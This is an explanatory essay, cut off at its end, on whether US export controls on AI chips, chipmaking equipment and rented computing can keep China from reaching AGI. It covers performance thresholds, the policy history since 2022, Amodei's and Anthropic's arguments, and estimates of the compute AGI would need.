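# Can export controls keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence?

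## What the export controls restrict

The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the memory and machines used to make them. Since November 2026, it has also restricted access to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that decides which technology exports need a licence, issued the first of these controls on October 7, 2022. Two administrations have revised the rules repeatedly since then, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

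Some supporters of the controls go further than the government and argue that a country short of computing power will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or will reach it too late to matter. AGI here means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Whether these supporters are right depends first on what the controls cover. The controls are narrower and more changeable than the term "chip ban" suggests.

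### Why AI needs special chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw video games. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it mostly means multiplying grids of those numbers. GPUs suit this work far better than ordinary processors because they do thousands of identical small calculations at once, while an ordinary processor works quickly through a few streams of instructions.

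Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, has steadily adapted its chips to this work. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe circuits that Nvidia added in 2017. Each circuit multiplies two small grids of numbers and adds a third, completing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock. They find that the 16-bit calculating speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, while the speed at which the chips can fetch data from memory has doubled only about every 3.3 years. A fast chip therefore sits idle part of the time, until its data arrives. To shorten these delays, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a costly kind that manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor.

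A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and developers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a single H100 would need about 3,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s working at 40% of their peak would need about a month.

Training builds a model by gradually adjusting its numbers as chips process practice problems or huge amounts of text. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or do a task. Laboratories also use chips for experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test an idea before a large run, and many of these fail. A laboratory with few chips has to train a smaller model, serve fewer users or try fewer ideas.

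Training and inference also depend on different parts of the hardware. A big training run spreads one job over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so it relies heavily on the links between chips. Inference depends more on memory, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's numbers to produce each word. A rule that blocks the best training chips can therefore still allow a very good inference chip, as the American rules once did.

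### Who makes them

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factory to make them, so TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) prints the circuits onto silicon. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The chips' high-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Server makers then build the finished chips into racks for data centres.

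Of the companies just named, only Nvidia is American. Washington reaches the others through its "foreign direct product" rules, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad if American technology, software or equipment was used to produce them. Under the December 2024 version, one American-origin chip inside a foreign chipmaking machine can bring the machine under US law, and BIS presumes that every such machine contains one, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a law firm's commentary. Allied governments also have their own controls. BIS expanded its list of restricted equipment in 2023, apparently to match recent Dutch and Japanese limits, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

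### Chips, machines and rented computing

Controls on finished chips act fastest. An exporter must apply for a licence, and BIS decides each application under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. "Case-by-case" review has no such presumption. The licence requirement covers exports to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Since 2023 it has also applied to those countries' companies wherever they operate, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad.

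Controls on chipmaking equipment work over years. They are meant to limit China's ability to produce its own chips, as Huawei and others are trying to do, and don't affect the existing stock. The 2022 rules covered equipment for Chinese factories making advanced memory or logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, and barred American citizens and residents from helping such factories without a licence. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, without which a Chinese-made processor has limited use for AI.

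Export controls largely did not cover rented computing until late 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It seemed, therefore, that a Chinese developer that could not lawfully buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would predict.

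### How a threshold works

The chip rules need a number that separates what an exporter may sell freely from what needs a licence. The main one is total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. The formula includes the number of bits because a chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so counting operations alone would give it a higher score for using them. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989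 × 16), far above the threshold of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia developed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion, and its TPP of about 2,370 is below the threshold.

Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it reached a TPP of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the processor, slowed the links and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links and added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that a buyer might otherwise collect many small chips that together equalled a restricted one. Under the revised test, a chip needs a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance density reaches 5.92.

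BIS set a second band just below those levels, in which exporters must notify the government before shipping. It begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to stay below both thresholds, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Position for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence since October 2022 |
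| H800 | 15,800 | Free of the chip threshold until October 2023, thanks to slower links |
| H20 | 2,370 | Under the threshold; licence since April 2025 all the same |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B300 | 56,000 | Presumption of denial |

Researchers often convert mixed collections of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power. By TPP, a B300 is about 3.5 H100-equivalents and an H20 about 0.15. The unit doesn't account for memory. An H200 counts as exactly one, although it has more and faster memory than an H100. The unit also understates how good the H20 is at inference, because the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

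A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve. If calculating speed keeps doubling about every 1.4 years, the best chips will be about eleven times faster in five years, while the fastest chips allowed under the threshold will be no faster than they are now. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between the B300 and the H20 at 23.6 times. Once Washington agreed to license the H200, the gap per chip fell to 3.54 times. Buyers can partly close such a gap by buying more chips, so they also compared performance per dollar. By that measure, the American advantage was 5.16 times over the H20 and 2.57 times over the H200.

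### The rules since 2022, and the reasons officials gave

The October 2022 rules covered both chips and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) states that the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips for military applications. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that officials gave a broader reason at a briefing six days later, tying the rules to a recent speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser. Sullivan's goal in key technologies was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", which concerns a country's technology as a whole rather than particular military users and uses.

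The October 2023 revision added the density test, more types of equipment and the rule on foreign subsidiaries. Officials continued to justify the controls on military grounds. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), commerce secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of a "clear focus on military applications". The announcement lists the bureau's concerns as faster military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, and facial recognition used in human rights abuses. In December 2024 BIS restricted further equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) again names advanced weapons and AI with military uses as the concern.

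In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule also put controls on the weights of certain advanced models, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI. It sorted countries into tiers and capped how many chips some of them could receive. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while still supplying countries that accepted security conditions. AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) quotes Raimondo's explanation for the administration's last round of rules, which was that the United States led in AI and AI chip design and had to keep that lead.

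Exporters never had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, shortly before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. The older controls on China stayed in force, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS also warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies could raise suspicion of a military or intelligence use. This warning is weaker than a licence requirement. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the eighteen months that followed as a gap in which data centres that Chinese firms could rent multiplied in places such as Singapore.

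In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed licences to ship its H20 chip to China, over concern that the chip might end up in supercomputers. In July Nvidia said that the US government had promised to grant the licences. Beijing then reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, to push them towards domestic chips.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than it had been allowed to sell in China, to approved customers there. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reported that the US government would take 25% of the sales and that Nvidia's newest chips would stay off limits. AFP put the H200 about 18 months behind those chips.

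The formal policy followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Total shipments of a given product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips, and the sale may not delay American orders. By the end of May, BIS had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters.

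The reasons had changed along with the policy. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule still refers to keeping American technological superiority, but its conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. Read literally, that is a much lower bar than Sullivan's, because the United States could stay ahead without having the largest lead it could get.

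US policy reversed direction again on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires licences for data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and it formally ends the global rule of January 2025. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. The dangers it lists are still military and intelligence ones, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

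That rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence (SI)" chips and models because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which borrows the existing legal meaning of artificial intelligence. A reader who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that Washington had set out to keep China from superintelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order has caused some confusion inside the government too.

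Officials did not name AGI among their aims at any of these steps, and the announcements of October 2023 and January 2026 do not contain the term. Mondaq's commentary on the December 2024 memory controls mentions a "race to artificial general intelligence", but that phrase came from the lawyers who wrote the commentary. Officials justified the controls by citing weapons, surveillance and a lead of varying size, and that justification could hold even if China reached AGI on schedule.

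## Prevention, delay or a lead: what is being claimed

Officials may not have justified the controls by talking about AGI, but many supporters have, and they make different claims. Some suggest that a shortage of chips will keep China from ever reaching AGI (the prevention claim). Others argue that China will get there later than it would with free access to chips (the delay claim), or that the United States will get there first (the lead claim).

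All three claims support the same policy, keeping and tightening the controls, so people switch between them without noticing. But a delay and a lead are different things, and either can happen without the other. If the controls delayed China by two years while American laboratories ran into trouble of their own, China could still reach artificial general intelligence first. And if the Americans would have won by a year anyway, the United States could lead even though the controls had delayed nobody.

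The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can roughly measure a lead by comparing American and Chinese models, but they can't measure a delay that way, because it depends on how China would have done if it had bought all the chips it wanted.

### Who claims what

Supporters seldom seem to state the prevention claim outright. Barath Harithas comes close in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Harithas notes that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs and that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, could take millions by 2030. China could match the largest American clusters of 2025, about 100,000 chips, by pooling smuggled chips, weakened export models and its own products. Harithas expects this to stop working once a frontier model requires millions of chips, when "cobbled-together strategies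 collapse under their own weight". But Harithas also calls the race an open contest and warns that China might find a route that needs fewer chips.

In 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without four things it gets from abroad: chipmaking equipment, American chips rented through foreign data centres, high-bandwidth memory, and capabilities taken from American models. But this claim is about competing today, and it holds only if China loses all four.

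The delay claim has more open support. Smith and Burack (2025), in *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, write for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the controls "were never designed to be 100% effective indefinitely". They say the aim was to prolong an American advantage through a critical period. Some of the best evidence for a delay comes from the heads of Chinese companies. *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After Washington restricted rented computing in November 2026, the president of Tencent admitted that training of the company's models would slow, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. AI Frontiers'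 *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), however, concluded that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking but had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality".

People in and around government mostly talk about a lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the United States "only six to nine months ahead of China" and added that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that selling China the best chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", Bloomberg Law reported in *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). The comparison fits a lead better than prevention, since the American landing in 1969 did not stop anyone else from going to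 the Moon. David Feith, testifying in June 2026, argued that America's advantage in compute would last only if policy preserved it, and said, "That is what export controls are for." Kyle Chan made a conditional claim to the House committee in April, saying that the United States would "hold the decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI.

Critics of the controls also conflate prevention with delay. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that controls alone "will not prevent" China from developing advanced AI further and that they will largely fail to slow it down. DeepSeek's success under the controls is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second, because DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips.

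As commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo distinguished these claims more clearly than most. According to van Gerven's *US Commerce Secretary* (2025), she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and the controls mere "speed bumps", and said the way to win was to out-innovate China. She believed in a lead but had little faith in a delay. Her department still issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week after the article appeared.

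### Amodei's 2025 essay

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published by Dario Amodei in January 2025, may be the most influential argument for using the controls to shape the arrival of AGI. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. DeepSeek had just released models that performed nearly as well as American ones at a much lower reported training cost. Critics took this as a sign that chips mattered less than the US government thought, but Amodei thought the controls had become more important.

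Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. Amodei argued that companies spend the savings on training a smarter model instead of buying fewer chips, because a smarter model is worth so much more to them. DeepSeek's costs roughly matched this trend, so they were no reason for anyone to want fewer chips. Amodei expected spending to keep rising until someone built AI that was "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". That would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, Amodei thought, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

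Several American companies would have those chips, but whether China had them would depend on the controls. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20, at a cost of around $1 billion. Amodei thought buyers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. In a footnote, he dismissed the idea that Chinese-made chips could be a substitute any time soon.

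If China got millions of chips, Amodei wrote, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent, money and industry to military use. If China did not get the chips, "we'll (at least temporarily) live in a unipolar world", in which only the United States and its allies had such models. Amodei did not know whether that world would last, but he thought that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

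The qualifiers "at least temporarily" and "could" make this weaker than a claim that export controls would prevent China from reaching artificial general intelligence. Amodei predicted that the United States would be first, and alone for a while, and said its lead might become permanent. In another footnote, he said the goal was to prevent military dominance and that China should still benefit from AI in medicine and science.

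"Millions of chips" is also vague. Harithas projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. By that count, China would have millions of chips before Amodei's two-year window opened. But the total is made up of weakened Nvidia models and Huawei's own chips, and it is divided among many owners. Amodei's argument depends on no single Chinese project being able to bring together millions of very good chips.

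The essay leaves aside copying and theft. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the discussion at *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one objection was that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. The reply was that a thief would probably still lack the compute to run them on a competitive scale.

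### Anthropic's 2028 paper

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. The company released it in May 2026, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating AI export controls, as The Decoder pointed out in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

In the future Anthropic wants, the US government cracks down on smuggling, cuts off China's access to rented chips abroad, tightens the controls on chipmaking equipment and acts against distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match a big American advance from that year until 2029 or 2030. In the future Anthropic fears, the government leaves these gaps open and Chinese models trail by only a few months.

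Anthropic does not promise prevention in either scenario. Even if everything goes to plan, China reaches the same level of AI a year or two after America. If the lead of "a few months" in the other scenario means three months, the whole programme would add nine to twenty-one months to the American lead.

Anthropic gives several reasons why a lead of a year or two would matter. American companies and agencies could use a new model to find and fix flaws in their software before China had a model that could exploit them. Laboratories with a comfortable lead would feel less pressure to skip safety tests. The US government would have more influence over the rules for AI and more bargaining power. A lead might also be self-reinforcing, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI systems increasingly help with the research.

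Anthropic also qualifies the idea of winning. It rejects the image of a race with a "finish line", and it accepts that China could overcome having slightly weaker AI by spreading it faster through its economy and security services. Both points make the outcome less clear-cut than the two "starkly different worlds" in Amodei's essay.

It is hard to tell how large a lead would be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Even the longest lead in Anthropic's range is a year shorter than that. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes a later essay in which Amodei wants the lead "as large as possible", so that American developers have room to slow down for safety. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear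 answer. If no size is stated, the claim that export controls will secure a lead is nearly impossible to disprove, because even a week would count.

### What Anthropic and Nvidia stand to gain

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that sell their models cheaply or give them away, and it prefers a future in which those laboratories have almost no customers outside a few autocracies. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also needs chips, and the House committee argues that every H200 made for China uses scarce memory and packaging capacity that could serve American customers.

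It is less clear how much Chinese competition costs Anthropic. Stellar Moments, a website that summarises interviews, quotes Amodei as telling Bloomberg that he had "almost never lost a deal to a Chinese model". Amodei's position has also changed. A critic in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recalls that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

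Nvidia, by contrast, has an interest in looser controls. Fortune (2025) noted that China could have been one of the largest markets for American AI chips, and the controls have also prompted a wave of investment in Chinese rivals. Nvidia was worth nearly $5 trillion in late 2025 and could become significantly richer with full access to Chinese buyers, according to The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied hard for that access. As summarised in the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), he argues publicly that the controls are futile because China can use its other strengths to build computing power on a large scale, while American companies lose markets and profits. Looser American rules might not bring the sales back, though, because Beijing has itself banned imports of some Nvidia chips,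 as Semafor reported in *China bans import of some Nvidia chips*.

Huang and Amodei may both believe everything they say, but each argues for the policy that suits his company. Much of their disagreement is about chip counts, smuggling and model performance, which other people can check.

### The prevention claim as seven premises

For a shortage of chips to keep China from AGI for good, seven things would have to be true:

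1. AGI takes more compute than China can assemble.
2. The controls leak little, so that smuggling, rented data centres and gaps in the rules do not make up the shortage.
3. Chinese-made chips do not fill the gap.
4. Better algorithms do not fill it either.
5. China cannot cheaply copy the capabilities that American laboratories have paid to develop.
6. AGI comes before any of this changes.
7. Whoever is first can stop the second from arriving.

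Premises 1 to 5 describe a barrier of chips and factories, which may not last because China may eventually build its own EUV machines, or AGI may come to need far less compute. In either case, the barrier keeps China from ever reaching AGI only if the United States gets there while the barrier still stands and then uses AGI to keep China out. Premises 6 and 7 cover these two conditions. Amodei's essay covers every item on this list except copying, and offers the last one only as a possibility.

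In early 2025, *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, similarly identified five assumptions behind American policy. Two, that controls will hold back Chinese chipmaking and that rivals cannot free-ride on American models, resemble premises 3 and 5. The other three concern markets and electricity, because Rhodium was examining American dominance of the whole industry.

The prevention claim needs all seven premises at full strength. The delay and lead claims can get by with less:

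| Premise | What the delay claim needs | What the lead claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| AGI takes more compute than China can assemble | Less compute means slower progress | The side with more compute tends to arrive sooner |
| The controls leak little | Leaks replace only part of what China loses | China's compute stays well below America's |
| Chinese chips do not fill the gap | They do not fill all of it | They do not fill it before the US reaches AGI |
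| Better algorithms do not fill the gap | Extra chips still help a laboratory with good algorithms | American algorithms are about as good |
| China cannot copy cheaply | Copying takes time | Nothing: a copy comes after the original |
| AGI comes before this changes | China has not yet made up the lost ground | The US arrives before China catches up |
| The first can stop the second | Nothing | Nothing |

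The delay claim still depends on when AGI arrives, because a delay can shrink to nothing or even reverse. If AGI is decades away and the controls push China to build a chip industry it would otherwise have neglected, China might reach AGI earlier than it would have without them. The lead claim can be true even if the leader cannot stop others from reaching AGI, but the lead is then less valuable.

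A person can find each of the seven premises convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. If each premise is 80% likely to be true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all seven are true is about 21%. At 90% each it is 48%, and at 95% it is 70%. The lead claim needs only five premises, all in weaker forms. At 90% each, the chance that all five are true is 59%.

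All of these percentages are invented, and multiplying them can mislead. Each should be the probability of a premise given that the ones before it are true, which is easy to forget. If AGI needs a thousand times more compute than China could otherwise assemble, then smuggled chips and clever algorithms hardly matter, and premises 2 to 4 become close to certain. Someone who judges each premise separately and then multiplies may get a figure that is far too low. The result also depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. If each premise were split in two and every half given 80%, the product would fall to about 4%, although nothing about the world would have changed. And 21% would be the chance that every step of this argument holds. The chance that China never reaches AGI could be higher, since China might fail for some other reason, such as AGI being too hard for everyone.

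### How the definition of AGI changes the claim

People in this debate use different thresholds for AI capability. Washington Examiner's *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* warns of AI "on par with human capability". That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, which takes skilled humans as the standard. Amodei's threshold in 2025 was higher, requiring a system to be smarter than almost everyone at almost everything. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, is a higher threshold still. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for strict controls depends on whether superintelligence is near.

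If the bar for what counts as AGI is low, AGI arrives sooner, which supports the premise about timing. But it also takes less compute to build, which weakens the premise that China cannot assemble enough. A high bar has the opposite effects. The prevention claim requires AGI to be both close and in need of a lot of compute, and a supporter who uses the low bar to estimate the date and the high bar to estimate the compute is using two different definitions of AGI.

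Definitions also differ over quantity. Amodei usually calls the milestone a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains as machines with Nobel-level ability across many fields. Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* describes a system that is smarter than top humans in most domains, works by itself for long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and runs much faster than a person. In June 2026 Amodei imagined 100 million such geniuses, including ten million assigned to military strategy and ten million to making drones.

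Running many copies of a model at high speed takes a great many chips, however good the model is. Suppose China trained or stole a model as capable as any American one but could run only 100,000 copies, while American companies ran ten million. China would have AGI by the usual definition, but hardly a country of geniuses. Chip controls are much more likely to keep China from running enough copies for such a country than from obtaining the model. Defining AGI by quantity therefore makes the prevention claim easier to defend, and makes China's ability to copy American models cheaply less of a threat to it. But China could gradually make up a shortage of copies by building or buying more chips.

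Any definition of AGI also leaves room for disagreement about when a country reached it, because AI systems improve unevenly. They beat experts at some work and fail at other work that most people find easy. Two careful judges could differ by a year or more, and a year is the low end of the lead that Anthropic hopes to secure.

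## How much computing power AGI would take

A chip shortage can keep China from AGI only if AGI takes more compute than China can assemble. Nobody knows how much it takes. Researchers have guessed by comparing AI with the human brain and by extending the trend of existing models. Brain-based figures for training alone run from about 10^28 to 10^41 operations, a ten-trillion-fold range. The gap in compute between the United States and China is tiny by comparison. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data on chips and data centres from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

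### Estimates from the human brain

The brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so estimates of the computing power AGI would take can start there. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, began by counting the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, the connections carry 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If computing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain, which is about the peak speed of a single H100.

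Carlsmith also scaled up from estimates for the retina, a patch of nerve tissue whose work computers can partly imitate. An older estimate, which assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, implies 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. Estimates based on newer neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals imply 10^16 to 10^20. The answer depends heavily on how much of the biology matters, which neuroscientists don't know.

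Even a correct figure would only cover running a mind. Training one means running it many times while it learns. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games of Go during training. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, addressed training in a 2020 draft report, which Epoch AI later summarised. Her report was about "transformative AI", a model whose copies would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That definition is based on impact, whereas AGI is usually defined by ability.

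Cotra's lowest estimate is based on the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain performing 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 by that age. Cotra's median for this comparison was much higher, at 10^28, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because a low figure implied that transformative AI should probably exist already. The highest estimate, 10^41, counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons evolved, assuming that the average ancestor was a nematode worm and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time.

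Most of Cotra's weight went to estimates in between, which assume a neural network that does about as much work per second as the brain:

training compute = (operations per second of experience) × (number of training examples) × (seconds of experience per example)

The last term, the time needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse, was the biggest source of uncertainty. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra allowed anything from one second to a billion seconds.

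The table converts these estimates into chips. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. Cotra's figures are based on 2020 methods, so the last column divides them by about 730, on the rough assumption that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to a third each year since.

| What training is compared with | Cotra's weight | Operations, 2020 methods | H100s needed for 100 days, 2026 methods |
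|---|---|---|---|
| One human upbringing | 5% | 10^28 | 4,000 |
| Brain-like network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 15% | 10^32 | 40 million |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 | 400 million |
| Brain-like network, feedback within about 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 12 billion |
| Brain-like network, feedback within about 32 years | 20% | 10^37 | 4 trillion |
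| All of evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 40 quadrillion |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. On these numbers, none of the rows describes a project that only America could carry out. China could do the first hundreds of times over, and nobody could do any of the others in 2026.

The six estimates are also less independent than they look. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that Cotra derived them from one narrow figure for the brain, which counts one operation each time a connection fires and then adds a tenfold margin. If that figure is wrong, all six estimates are wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the approach on the blog Cold Takes, agreed that it "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which they almost certainly won't. Economists still use the numbers, perhaps because they have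 no better ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its computing requirement for AGI from Cotra, with a central value of about 3 × 10^36 operations and a range from 10^33 to 10^41.

Cotra correctly expected compute to drive progress, but her report put the most likely arrival of transformative AI around 2050, which now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had expected effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. She therefore underestimated how fast developers would approach the amount of compute she thought transformative AI would need. Her estimate of that amount will remain untested until somebody builds AGI.

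### Extending the trend of existing models

The other approach extrapolates from existing models rather than from the brain. As developers use more compute to train a model, its errors in predicting text shrink along a fairly smooth curve. A forecaster can extend the curve to estimate how much compute would reduce errors to the level that AGI would need, but nobody knows what that level is.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a curve of the company's pretraining loss on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it receives any further training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives values of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. No value on that scale obviously corresponds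 to AGI.

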